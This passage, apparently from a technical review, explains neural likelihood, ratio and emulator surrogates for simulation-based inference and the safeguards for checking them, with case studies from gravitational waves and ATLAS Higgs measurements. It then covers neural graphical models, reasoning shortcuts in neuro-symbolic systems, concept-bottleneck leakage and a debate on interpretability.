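A Markov chain sampler then draws from this posterior. *Bayesian model comparison for simulation-based inference* (2022) notes that this extra step makes inference much slower than with a network that outputs the posterior directly.

Learning the likelihood has the advantage of keeping the prior outside the network. Suppose the engineers simulate the faulty machine with a fault in half of the runs instead of 1%. The alarm still sounds in 90% of the runs with a fault and 5% of the others, so a likelihood network learns the correct alarm probabilities. A posterior network trained on the same runs would learn a fault probability of 0.947 after an alarm instead of the correct 0.154. If the engineers later raise the prior from 0.01 to 0.05, the likelihood network needs no retraining, and Bayes' rule gives the correct new fault probability of 0.486.

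*Sequential Neural Likelihood* (2018) uses this freedom to choose which simulations to run. According to *Simulation-based Inference for High-dimensional Data using Surjective Sequential Neural Likelihood Estimation* (2023), the first round draws parameters from the prior, runs the simulator and fits the network. Each later round does the same with parameters drawn from the surrogate's posterior for the real data. This gives more accuracy with fewer simulations, but the network is then specialized to one dataset.

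In *Sequential Neural Methods for Likelihood-free Inference*, Durkan, Papamakarios and Murray (2018) found that simulating wherever the network is most uncertain gave no meaningful improvement over the simpler rule.

Researchers disagree about whether to learn the likelihood or the posterior. Durkan and colleagues found learning the likelihood more efficient in their experiments. Frazier, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation*, prove similar accuracy guarantees for both and usually prefer the posterior network, since it needs no Markov chain. Learning the likelihood suits experiments with many repeated trials. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, points out that the network can train on simulations of single trials. Multiplying its outputs then gives the likelihood of any number of trials.

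### Learning a ratio

Neural ratio estimation replaces the density with a classifier. Half of the training examples pair parameters with the data they produced, and the other half pair them with data from an unrelated run. If *s* is the probability that the classifier gives to a matching pair, the best possible classifier satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$$

Multiplying this ratio by the prior gives the posterior. In the machine example, a fault and an alarm occur together in a matching pair with probability 0.009, and in a mismatched pair with probability 0.01 × 0.0585 = 0.000585. The best classifier therefore outputs 0.939 for this combination. The ratio of the two probabilities is 15.4, and multiplying it by the prior of 0.01 gives a posterior fault probability of 0.154.

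A ratio network learns to tell two sets of samples apart, which is often easier than learning a full density. But Boelts, Lueckmann and colleagues (2022) point out in *Flexible and efficient simulation-based inference for models of decision-making* that it can't generate data, so unlike a likelihood network it can't also serve as an emulator.

### Emulating the output

Some simulators always return the same output for the same parameters, and a separate, explicit formula describes the measurement noise. An emulator of such a simulator has to learn only its output, not the noise. For gravitational waves in Gaussian noise, the log-likelihood is, apart from a constant, minus half the squared distance between the data and the predicted wave, measured in units of the noise. An engineer can read this formula and compare an emulated wave directly with a simulated one.

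The emulator needs to be more accurate when the signal is stronger relative to the noise. If its wave is off by 1% of the signal's size, the log-likelihood of the true parameters falls by an average of 0.03 nats for a signal 24 times as strong as the noise, but by 50 nats for one 1,000 times as strong, like the loudest of the simulated LISA signals in the previous section. An emulator that is adequate for today's detectors could therefore be far too inaccurate for a future one.

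### An error that improves the ESS

Reweighting can't correct the error in the earlier surrogate, which gave a faulty machine an alarm probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9. That error lowered the posterior probability of a fault to 0.092 and kept the machine running. The proposal network from the previous section draws 50 faults in 1,000 samples after an alarm. With the surrogate's likelihood, each fault has a weight of 0.5 × 0.01/0.05 = 0.1 and every other draw still has a weight of 0.0521, so the estimate is again 0.092. The effective sample size rises to 965, from 815 with the correct likelihood, even though the estimate is less accurate, because the surrogate's error happens to bring the target closer to the proposal.

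An inspector who has read the sensor simulation, the prior and the stopping rule would also need the surrogate's output to predict what the machine does.

### A hundredth of a nat

When observations are independent given the parameters, their log-likelihoods add up, and so do the surrogate's errors. Random errors of either sign partly cancel, but the average error accumulates in proportion to the number of observations. Suppose the surrogate favors one parameter value over another by an average of 0.01 nats per observation more than the simulator does. After 100 observations, the log posterior odds have shifted by 1 nat, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. After 1,000, they have shifted by 10 nats, so two values that should be equally probable get odds of about 22,000 to 1.

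A small mistake in normalization is enough to produce such an error. Suppose the surrogate's probabilities add up to 1.01 for one parameter value and 1 for another, but are otherwise correct. Each observation then adds log 1.01, or about 0.01 nats, in favor of the first value. Density networks rule this out because their architecture makes the total exactly 1, but a network that learns likelihood values by ordinary regression has no such constraint.

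A density network can still put its probability in slightly the wrong place. Suppose measurements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the surrogate's curve is shifted by 0.05. The divergence from the simulator is only 0.00125 nats per observation, which would be hard to notice in a training loss. With a flat prior, the resulting estimate is off by 0.05 on average, however much data there is. Meanwhile the posterior gets narrower:

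| Observations | Posterior standard deviation | Bias, in posterior standard deviations | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.5 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 1.6 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 5.0 | 0.1% |

More real data therefore requires a better surrogate. Frazier and colleagues prove accuracy guarantees that require the number of simulated datasets to grow faster than the number of observations, and faster still with more parameters and summary statistics. For five parameters, ten summaries, 1,000 observations and a fairly smooth posterior, their bound suggests about 178,000 simulated datasets, ignoring a logarithmic factor. They mention published work that got good results with about 10,000, though for fewer than 1,000 observations. The guarantees also assume that the simulator can reproduce the observed summaries.

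### Likelihood networks for reaction times

Fengler and colleagues wanted psychologists to be able to download a trained likelihood and use it on a laptop. For each model, they drew 1.5 million parameter settings and ran 100,000 simulations at each one, 150 billion in total. They smoothed each set of simulations into an estimated likelihood and trained a small network to predict its logarithm from the parameters, the choice and the reaction time.

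The simplest drift-diffusion model has a known likelihood, so the network's results can be checked against exact ones. On simulated datasets of 1,024 trials, the network recovered the parameters almost as well as the exact likelihood did, and its posterior variances closely matched the exact ones. The paper makes no claim about parameters outside the training range.

Boelts and colleagues trained a density network for the same model on 100,000 simulations, about a millionth as many as Fengler's team used. They tested it and Fengler's downloaded network on 100 simulated datasets of 100 trials each. They measured how well a classifier could distinguish draws from each surrogate's posterior from draws from the exact one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect accuracy. The density network scored 0.65 and the downloaded network 0.70, so neither posterior was exact. The density network passed a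 calibration test, but the downloaded network systematically underestimated the distance between the boundaries and overestimated the fixed delay.

When the same test was run on the same two surrogates with 1,000 trials per dataset, it showed systematic biases in some parameters for both, although the density network's were smaller. A psychologist who had tested a surrogate only on short experiments would not have seen these biases. Pooling the posteriors of five density networks with different random starting weights reduced them.

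### Retraining against the true likelihood

Sometimes the likelihood is known but slow, and a surrogate saves time. Negri and Samajdar (2025), in *Neural likelihood estimators for flexible Gravitational wave data analysis*, use this approach for merging black holes. Their method, FLEX, trains a new network of about 15,000 weights for each signal:

1. Compute the true likelihood at about 100,000 parameter settings, concentrated where it seems to be high.
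2. Train the network to predict these values from nine parameters.
3. Run a Markov chain on the network to get 5,000 posterior samples.
4. Compute the true likelihood at those samples and divide it by the network's value to get weights.
5. If the ESS is below 50% of the number of samples, add about 20,000 new points, including the rejected samples, and train again.

The weights in step 4 do reveal the surrogate's error, because their numerator is the true likelihood. The 50% threshold is fairly lenient. If the log-likelihood errors are normally distributed across the samples, it allows a standard deviation of about 0.83 nats.

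Of 99 simulated signals, only two passed after the first round, when the median efficiency was 5.7%. About half had passed after the second round, and one still failed after the sixth. First-round networks often produced a false peak. In one example, the network found the correct mass ratio near 0.9 but also a false peak near 0.1. The Markov chain visited the false peak, where the true likelihood was low, and the next round of training removed it.

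The check is less reliable when the network wrongly gives a real peak a low likelihood, because the chain may never go there, in which case none of the weights will reveal the mistake. To reduce this risk, Negri and Samajdar add points from chains that explore a flattened version of the posterior. They still list multiple peaks as a weakness, along with additional parameters and very loud signals.

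On GW150914, the first gravitational wave detected, FLEX needed 180,000 true likelihood evaluations and 40 minutes of processor time, while a standard sampler needed 13 million and almost 11 hours. The posteriors for each parameter were statistically indistinguishable, but FLEX put the logarithm of *p*(*y*) at 285.2 instead of 286.1. Negri and Samajdar suspect errors in the tails of the distribution, but still consider FLEX accurate enough to compare models of the waves. This seems optimistic, since their results for four such models span only 284.3 to 285.2, a range no larger than FLEX's error. The comparison would still be valid if the error were about the same for every model.

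One of the four models, NRSur7dq4, is itself a surrogate for numerical solutions of Einstein's equations. In the analysis that uses it, the "true" likelihood that FLEX checks against already contains an emulator, so a perfect ESS would show only that one approximation matches another.

### The Higgs boson at ATLAS

The ATLAS experiment at CERN used ratio networks to measure the rate of off-shell Higgs production, in which proton collisions produce Higgs bosons with far more than their usual mass. Physicists can combine this rate with the rate at the usual mass to infer the Higgs boson's width, which is inversely related to its lifetime. The predicted width is 4.1 MeV, hundreds of times too small for the detector to resolve directly.

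The quantity of interest is the signal strength μ, which is 1 if the standard theory is right and 0 if there is no off-shell production. Quantum interference between the Higgs signal and the background makes the data depend on μ in a nonlinear way, so no single summary of a collision is best for every value. The ATLAS Collaboration (2024), in *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS*, writes the likelihood ratio for a collision *y* as

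$$\frac{p(y \mid \mu)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{1}{\nu(\mu)} \sum_J f_J(\mu)\,\nu_J\,\frac{p_J(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here *J* runs over the physical processes, ν<sub>*J*</sub> is the expected number of collisions from each, ν(μ) is the expected total, and *p*<sub>ref</sub> is a fixed reference distribution. The networks supply only the ratios at the end. The functions *f*<sub>*J*</sub>, which describe how each process depends on μ, come from theory, and a physicist can read them.

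In a traditional histogram analysis, a classifier only helps sort collisions into bins. Simulation then gives the expected count in each bin, and a standard formula gives the likelihood. A poor classifier makes that analysis less sensitive but doesn't bias it. In the new method, the classifier's output is part of the likelihood, so a poor classifier can bias the result.

For the measurement itself, the ATLAS Collaboration (2024), in *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production in the H\*→ZZ→4ℓ decay channel*, trained between 100 and 700 networks for each process on 14 measured properties of each collision. The analysis also had 127 nuisance parameters, which represent uncertainties such as the energy calibration of the detector. On the same data, the two methods gave these results:

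| | Histogram | Neural ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Signal strength, with 68% interval | 0.79 (0.02 to 2.00) | 0.87 (0.33 to 1.62) |
| Expected evidence for off-shell production | 0.5σ | 1.3σ |
| Observed evidence | 0.8σ | 2.5σ |

The expected figures are the fairer comparison because the observed one partly reflects luck. If the standard theory is right, only about 11% of experiments would give evidence at least this strong. Combined with a second decay channel, the evidence reached 3.7σ. The estimated width was 4.3 MeV, with a 68% interval from 2.4 to 7.0 MeV.

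To check the networks, the collaboration used the estimated ratios to reweight simulated collisions from one value of μ to another, and compared the results with direct simulations. It trained another classifier to distinguish simulated from reweighted collisions, and the classifier couldn't. It also ran the analysis on simulated data with known values of μ and recovered those values across the range tested. The analysis still recovered μ when a different simulator produced the main background.

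The collaboration repeatedly resampled the networks in each ensemble, measured how much the estimate of μ changed, and included this spread as another nuisance parameter to carry the surrogate's uncertainty into the result. Limited training contributed less than 0.01 to a total uncertainty of about 0.5 to 0.75, far less than limited collider data did.

The confidence intervals come from artificial experiments, which in principle account for any bias in the ratios. But the collaboration created those experiments by reweighting a large simulated sample with network-estimated ratios. If the networks that generate the artificial data share an error with those that analyze it, the intervals can be wrong but still look correct. The tests on directly simulated data are therefore better evidence that the measurement is sound.

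### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| True likelihood at the surrogate's posterior samples | a likelihood that can be computed | peaks that the surrogate rules out |
| Spot checks against new simulations | more runs of the simulator | small errors, and features nobody compares |
| Retraining near the real data | more runs for each dataset | regions that the surrogate rules out |
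| Spread between several networks | repeated training | errors that all the networks share |
| Coverage tests | hundreds of complete analyses | errors that affect only unusual data |

Spot checks against the full simulation are the simplest safeguard, and they reveal large errors quickly. Suppose a faulty machine sets off an alarm with probability 0.9 in the full simulation. If the surrogate gives 0.5, then 100 full simulation runs with a fault will reveal the error, because about 90 will have an alarm. If the surrogate gives 0.891, the difference reaches two standard errors only after about 4,400 runs, and those runs check only one parameter setting and a yes-or-no output.

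Coverage tests measure the accumulated error directly, provided that each simulated dataset is as large as the real one and comes from the original simulator. If the surrogate generates the test data to save time, it will pass however badly it approximates the simulator. The test takes a lot of computation because each repetition requires a new Markov chain and, with sequential methods, new training. Negri and Samajdar's analysis of 99 signals was a test of this kind, including the retraining. The overall result was consistent with correct coverage, but 99 repetitions are too few to rule out a modest bias.

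A surrogate that passes all these checks can still fail on real data. *Estimating Marginal Likelihoods in Likelihood-Free Inference via Neural Density Estimation* (2025) notes that sequential neural likelihood is sensitive to misspecification, as simulation-based methods commonly are. When the model is misspecified, the surrogate has to extrapolate, just as a posterior network does, and more simulations from the same model wouldn't fix this.

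## Graphical models whose conditional distributions are neural networks

Engineers can check a likelihood surrogate by running the simulator it approximates. When a neural network instead defines how one variable in a graphical model depends on others, there is nothing to compare it with. The graph still shows which variables those are and guarantees the conditional independences that follow from its structure, but it doesn't guarantee that a learned variable named "pedestrian" detects pedestrians.

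### What the arrows guarantee

A directed graphical model has a node for each variable, with arrows into it from its parents, the variables it directly depends on. The joint distribution is then a product with one factor per variable:

$$p(x_1, \ldots, x_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(x_k \mid \mathrm{pa}_k)$$

Here the *x*'s include observed variables as well as latent ones, and pa<sub>*k*</sub> stands for the parents of *x<sub>k</sub>*.

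Suppose the faulty machine's alarm also depends on whether the room is hot, and the alarm sends a text message to a technician. Arrows run from the fault and the temperature to the alarm, and from the alarm to the message. If each variable has two values, specifying an arbitrary joint distribution over all four takes 15 numbers. A distribution that factorizes according to this graph takes only eight: one each for the fault and the temperature, four for the alarm and two for the message.

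The guarantees come from the missing arrows. No arrow or common cause connects the fault and the temperature, so they are independent before we observe anything. No arrow runs directly from the fault to the message, so once we know whether the alarm sounded, learning the message doesn't change the probability of a fault. An arrow only permits a dependence, because a network's output may not depend on a parent at all, as with the decoder of a collapsed variational autoencoder.

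Independent causes can become dependent once we observe their common effect. Suppose the room is hot 20% of the time, and false alarms have probability 0.17 in a hot room and 0.02 in a cool one, which averages to the original 0.05. After an alarm, the probability of a fault is still 0.154 if we don't know the temperature. It falls to 0.051 if we learn that the room is hot, because the heat accounts for the alarm, an effect statisticians call explaining away. If the room is cool, the probability rises to 0.313. With the threshold of 0.10, the machine should therefore keep running in a hot room and stop in a cool one.

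If the arrows represent causes, the diagram also shows where an intervention acts. Pressing the alarm's test button turns the alarm on whatever the state of its usual causes, which corresponds to removing the arrows into the alarm and keeping every other factor unchanged. The probability of a fault therefore stays at 0.01, but the technician still gets a message.

All of this holds whether a table, a formula or a neural network supplies the probability of an alarm.

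### Three ways to put networks into the graph

The structured variational autoencoder, which *Composing graphical models with neural networks for structured representations and fast inference* (2016) introduced, keeps a graphical model for the latent variables and uses a neural decoder for the observations. For example, a machine's hidden condition today might depend on its condition yesterday, while a network turns each day's condition into a distribution over vibration recordings. *Structured Recognition for Generative Models with Explaining Away* (2022) explains how the inference network differs from an ordinary encoder. It outputs factors that approximate the likelihood, and the system multiplies them by the written prior:

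$$q(x \mid y) \propto p(x) \prod_k r_k(x_k \mid y)$$

The prior's dependencies therefore carry over to the approximate posterior. As with a likelihood network, engineers can change the prior without retraining.

The errors of ordinary encoders can still occur here, and a separate factor for each variable can't represent explaining away. The fault and the temperature are independent in the prior, and they stay independent when the prior is multiplied by one factor for each variable. If the approximate posterior gives the fault a probability of 0.154, that probability is the same whether the room is hot or cool, so the machine stops in a hot room when it should keep running.

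Deep structural causal models go further by separating each variable's mechanism from its randomness. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) writes each variable as

$$x_k := f_k(\varepsilon_k;\, \mathrm{pa}_k)$$

where the *f*'s are the mechanisms, which networks can supply, and the ε's are independent noise terms. This makes it possible to ask counterfactual questions, such as whether an alarm that sounded in a hot room would have sounded in a cool one. The calculation infers the noise from what happened, sets the temperature to cool, then reruns the mechanisms with the same noise.

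The answer to a counterfactual question depends on the form of the mechanism, which data may not reveal. Suppose a warning lamp is lit half the time in hot rooms and half the time in cool ones. It may follow a hidden coin toss and ignore the temperature, or it may light on heads in hot rooms and on tails in cool rooms. Both mechanisms fit all the data and correctly predict what happens if someone heats the room. But if the lamp is lit in a hot room, the first mechanism implies that it would also have been lit in a cool room, while the second implies that it would have been dark. For this reason, the review *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models* (Poinsot, Leite and colleagues, 2024) examines what each method has to assume to answer counterfactual questions, even when the causal diagram is known.

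DeepProbLog puts networks into a logic program. In ProbLog, the language it extends, a programmer writes facts with probabilities and rules that combine them. *DeepProbLog* (2018) lets a network supply some of the probabilities, provided that its outputs add up to 1. The rest of the program keeps its usual meaning. The standard example adds two handwritten digits:

```
addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, X2), digit(Y, Y2), Z is X2 + Y2.
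```

X and Y are images of digits, and a network turns each one into ten probabilities. Suppose the first image is a 2 with probability 0.7 and a 7 with probability 0.3, and the second is a 3 with probability 0.9 and an 8 with probability 0.1. The program then gives a sum of 5 a probability of 0.63, a sum of 10 a probability of 0.34 and a sum of 15 a probability of 0.03. Training needs only the correct sums as labels, because the program can calculate how each digit probability affects the probability of the right sum. In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), this method learned faster and was more accurate than a plain network. DeepProbLog's network only had to recognize ten digits, whereas the plain network had to learn 100 combinations of them.

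In all three designs, a reader can see where an intervention acts, but not the form of any dependence that a network supplies. An intervention can also give a network inputs outside the range of its training data. If someone heats the room to 50 °C, the diagram correctly shows which factors stay the same, but the alarm network may not have been trained on such a temperature.

### Different latent variables, the same data

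The meaning of a learned variable is even less secure. Suppose a variational autoencoder has two latent variables, *a* and *b*, with independent standard normal priors, and the decoder happens to use *a* for temperature and *b* for wear. Now define

$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

*u* and *v* are also independent standard normal variables. A second decoder can convert them back into *a* and *b* and then apply the original decoder. The two models give every dataset the same probability, so no amount of data can distinguish them, even though each latent variable in the second model mixes temperature and wear. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable.

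In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved the general result that unsupervised learning can't reliably give each underlying factor its own latent variable without assumptions about both the models and the data. Several training methods encourage this separation, but in the paper's experiments, well-separated models seemed impossible to identify without supervision.

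Additional information can remove much of the ambiguity. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) shows that the latent variables become identifiable, up to trivial transformations, if their distributions are suitably constrained. An observed condition such as the season can provide such a constraint. Suppose that *a* has variance 1 in winter and 4 in summer, and *b* always has variance 1. Then *u* and *v* have a correlation of 0.6 in summer, so a model that requires its latent variables to be independent within each season can use *a* and *b* but not *u* and *v*.

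This still doesn't show which variable is the temperature, because swapping or rescaling the variables gives an equally good model. To find out, someone has to compare the variables with thermometer readings.

### Right sums, wrong digits

A written rule that uses the variables seems to solve this problem, since DeepProbLog's program says that the digits are numbers to be added. But researchers have found many cases in which such systems give correct answers from incorrect concepts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) review these "reasoning shortcuts" in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. (Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with written rules.)

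In their example, the training set has two pairs of images. A 4 and a 5 have the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 have the label 5. The network could learn the right digits, but it could also classify every 4 as a 3, every 5 as a 6, every 3 as a 1 and every 2 as a 4. The sums are then 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, so the training loss is just as low. Given a 3 and a 4, however, this network would classify them as a 1 and a 3 and return 4 instead of 7.

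One can count the alternatives. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 mappings fit the data and 59 of them are wrong. More data or more labels reduce the number:

| Training information | Mappings that fit |
|---|---|
| The two sums | 60 |
| The two sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The two sums and the two products | 4 |
| Sums, products and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |
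| The two sums, plus 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

With sums and products together, the network can still swap 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, without changing either result, so Marconato and colleagues are not quite right to state that the two together leave only the intended mapping.

Even complete data may not be enough for a network to learn the intended concepts. Suppose each image shows a 0 or a 1, and the label records whether the digits in two images differ. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 gets every label right. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) describes a similar problem in driving. If the rule is to stop for a red light or a pedestrian, a network can classify pedestrians as red lights and still choose the right action on every training image. But its explanation for stopping would cite a red light that isn't there. If engineers reuse the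 network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive on with pedestrians in the road. A formal proof that the vehicle stops whenever the network outputs "pedestrian" would not show that it stops for actual pedestrians.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. In the digit task, each training pair contained only even or only odd digits. The driving task used computer-generated scenes, with a further test under the ambulance's rules. These are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, averaged over ten runs:

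| System | Sums | Digits | Driving actions | Driving concepts | Actions under ambulance rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Concept bottleneck, some concepts labeled | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Plain network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

DeepProbLog got nearly all the sums right even though it misidentified nearly all the digits. Bortolotti and colleagues chose tasks they knew had shortcuts, so this result isn't typical of DeepProbLog, but it shows that correct answers can be almost no evidence of correct concepts. The written rules were still useful, because although DeepProbLog chose worse driving actions than the plain network under the original rules, it chose better ones when the rules changed.

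### Finding and removing shortcuts

The same benchmark includes a program that counts, before training, how many mappings fit a task. If the rule is that three yes-or-no inputs must all be true, six mappings fit even with complete training data. If the rule is that an odd number of them must be true, 24 fit with complete data and 192 with a single training example. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) instead tests whether exactly one mapping satisfies the constraints, and traces shortcuts to symmetries in those constraints.

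Marconato and colleagues present a theorem for cases where the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label. If only one mapping from images to concepts fits the rules and the training data, any DeepProbLog network that predicts the labels perfectly must have learned the intended concepts on the kinds of input it trained on. Addition meets this condition if the training pairs cover every sum and the network reads each image separately. Someone can therefore use the rules and the training data to check that the concepts' names will be correct, without looking inside the network. This check can be more informative than a high accuracy score, but the theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so a trained network still needs testing.

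If several mappings fit, engineers can label some concepts directly. This works but takes a lot of labeling, because a flexible network can fit the labeled combinations of concepts and still misclassify the others. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) presents a method that needs only a few labeled examples of each concept and classifies a new input by its distance from the average of each concept's examples. If the concepts form well-separated clusters, this removes as many shortcuts as labeling everything. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tie each network output to exactly one logical statement, which significantly reduced shortcuts on variants of the digit task.

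Success on digits may not carry over to harder images. Marconato and colleagues list four remedies that researchers have tried on real driving images, including concept labels and labeled examples of this kind, and none prevented every shortcut.

Another option is to have the system output its uncertainty about the concepts. The bears method trains several networks to predict the right labels through different concepts, then averages their predictions. If one network mistakes a pedestrian for a red light and another doesn't, the average is uncertain about both concepts but can remain confident about green lights. Five to ten networks were enough in practice, and engineers can then label the concepts on which the predictions differ. A single network usually can't express this uncertainty if it predicts each concept independently. For an image of a 1 and a 0 with the label "different", it should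 give probability one half each to (1, 0) and (0, 1). Independent predictions can't represent this distribution, just as the wake-sleep algorithm's independent units couldn't represent two competing causes. A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids this limitation by using a diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step.

### Extra information inside a named concept

A concept bottleneck model has an encoder that predicts named concepts, such as the color of a bird's wings, and a head that predicts an outcome, such as the species, from those concepts. A user can read the concepts and correct any that are wrong. The head is usually learned too, so labeling every concept doesn't ensure that the rest of the system uses it as a person would.

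A predicted concept is often a number between 0 and 1, which can carry more information than a yes or a no. Suppose a network always recognizes correctly whether a machine's guard is closed. When the guard is closed, it outputs 0.91 if the machine is about to fail and 0.93 if not. A person would read both outputs as "closed", but the head can use the difference to predict the failure. This is called information leakage. In an example from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), the concepts are "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the task is to tell odd digits from even ones in a dataset that contains no 4s or 5s. Both concepts are always false, yet their predicted probabilities still help to predict whether a digit is odd or even.

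Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) define a measure in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. For a true concept *c*, its predicted value *ĉ* and the outcome *y*, concept-task leakage is

$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}; y) - I(c; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and *H* is the uncertainty about the outcome. If the true state of the guard reveals nothing about failures and the network's output reveals everything, the leakage is 1, its maximum. A companion measure compares how much the predicted concepts reveal about each other with how much the true ones do.

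Accuracy hardly reflects leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on the same synthetic data, and both predicted the concepts and the outcome with about 99% accuracy. When the predicted concepts were replaced with the true ones, one model did as well as a head trained on true concepts, while the other's accuracy was 0.30 lower. On images of three-dimensional shapes, both models in a pair had perfect accuracy, but when given the true concepts, one was 0.67 less accurate than such a head. A user who corrected the concepts in either of the leaky models would have made the predictions much worse.

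Stronger training on the concept labels reduced leakage but didn't eliminate it. The reliable remedy in these experiments was to train the encoder and the head separately and to round each concept to yes or no before passing it to the head. *Promises and Pitfalls* is less optimistic about rounding, because even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about the data. But if the encoder is never trained on the outcome, training at least doesn't favor concepts that carry hidden information about the outcome.

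The strict remedy can discard useful information when the list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatments from biopsy images. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no concept on the list describes. A strict bottleneck cannot use that information, even if the input contains traces of it. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that incomplete lists are normal and that some leakage can be benign. On a dataset of bird photographs, models that limited leakage lost more accuracy when they had fewer concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes letting extra information through, but training the model to predict well when a user has corrected every concept.

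Users rarely correct every concept, which is a problem for this proposal because a partial correction can do harm. For example, the digit adder reads a 4 and a 5 as 3 and 6 and returns the correct sum of 9. If a user corrects only the 3 to a 4, the sum becomes 10. Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for benign leakage are that the extra information covers what the concepts lack, and that each concept's information stays in its own place. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds almost exactly. Verghese and colleagues add a penalty for any correction that increases the error. Together with Espinosa Zarlenga's training, this penalty made harm from partial corrections much rarer and smaller without reducing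 accuracy.

Leakage scores also need careful interpretation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and the one with by far the lowest concept-task leakage (0.0017, against 0.05 to 0.11 for the others) predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Its score is low because its concepts don't affect the label. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The concepts then carry no information about the outcome, so any remaining ability to predict it must come from leakage. In this test, a model that represents dependencies between concepts showed no sign of leakage, while a model that learns without human concept labels leaked strongly.

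### Wentworth's argument about labels

In a 2022 post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that probabilistic models look readable mainly because of their labels. The post uses a textbook diagram in which the season affects both the rain and the sprinkler, either of which can make the sidewalk wet and therefore slippery. The words "rain" and "sprinkler" make the diagram seem easy to understand, but they aren't part of the mathematics, and the same equations could describe how exercise and room temperature affect someone's sleep. If random strings replaced the names, the model would make the same predictions but look far less readable.

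Wentworth sees interpretability as the problem of connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world. Even if a node is labeled "tree", someone has to check that it responds to trees, just as they would for an unlabeled neuron in a network. Wentworth suggests that we may be lucky that deep learning is winning, because an unlabeled network doesn't give anyone a false sense of understanding.

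The digit experiments support much of this. DeepProbLog's program contains the word `digit`, yet its network got nearly every digit wrong. However, the mathematics sometimes does determine what a variable means. If the training data cover every sum and the network reads each image separately, only one mapping fits, so one could work out which output stands for 7 even if every name were a random string. This wouldn't be possible with the rule about whether two bits differ. How much a variable's meaning depends on its label therefore varies from model to model, and for small models one can calculate it. The meaning of an observed variable is also easier to check than that of a learned one, because a name like "alarm" records which wire the signal came from and an engineer can inspect that wire.

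One commenter on the post argued that the number of unlabeled parameters matters for interpretability. If a probabilistic program needs five and a neural network needs 5,000 for the same task, the program is easier to interpret, but if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable. This seems right, and it's a good reason to doubt that today's small, readable models show what very large ones would be like. For the hybrid models described here, the count has to include the networks' weights. DeepProbLog's addition rule is one line long, but its digit network has far more parameters than anyone could read. The rule does provide a small number of places to test, so an engineer can show the network a few hundred labeled digits and find a shortcut it has learned within minutes.

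Another reply was that structure limits what a system can compute. A large Bayesian network (another name for a directed graphical model) produces its answers through a known inference algorithm, while a neural network can compute its answers in almost any way. If researchers discovered that a neural network was running Bayesian inference on some huge graph, they would consider it great progress, even if they couldn't interpret the graph. With a graphical model, they know this from the start. A commenter in the thread partly accepted this, but pointed out that the graph, like a neural network, is just a circuit with local connections.

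Research on leakage suggests that this limit is stronger when less information can pass through each variable. A digit variable with ten possible values can carry at most log 10, or about 2.3 nats, of information about the image to the rest of the program, whatever the network does internally. A variable that can take any real value has no such limit, so a diagram that routes everything through one may restrict very little. If an inference network replaces the inference algorithm, we also no longer know without further analysis what algorithm the system runs.

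A related comment distinguished systems trained end to end from systems whose parts each learn a job that people have defined. Later tests by Parisini and colleagues support this distinction. Leakage was close to zero when the encoder and the head learned separately with yes-or-no concepts, and it appeared when they learned together. The comment also warned of a possible loss of performance, which occurs in strict bottlenecks when the concepts are incomplete.

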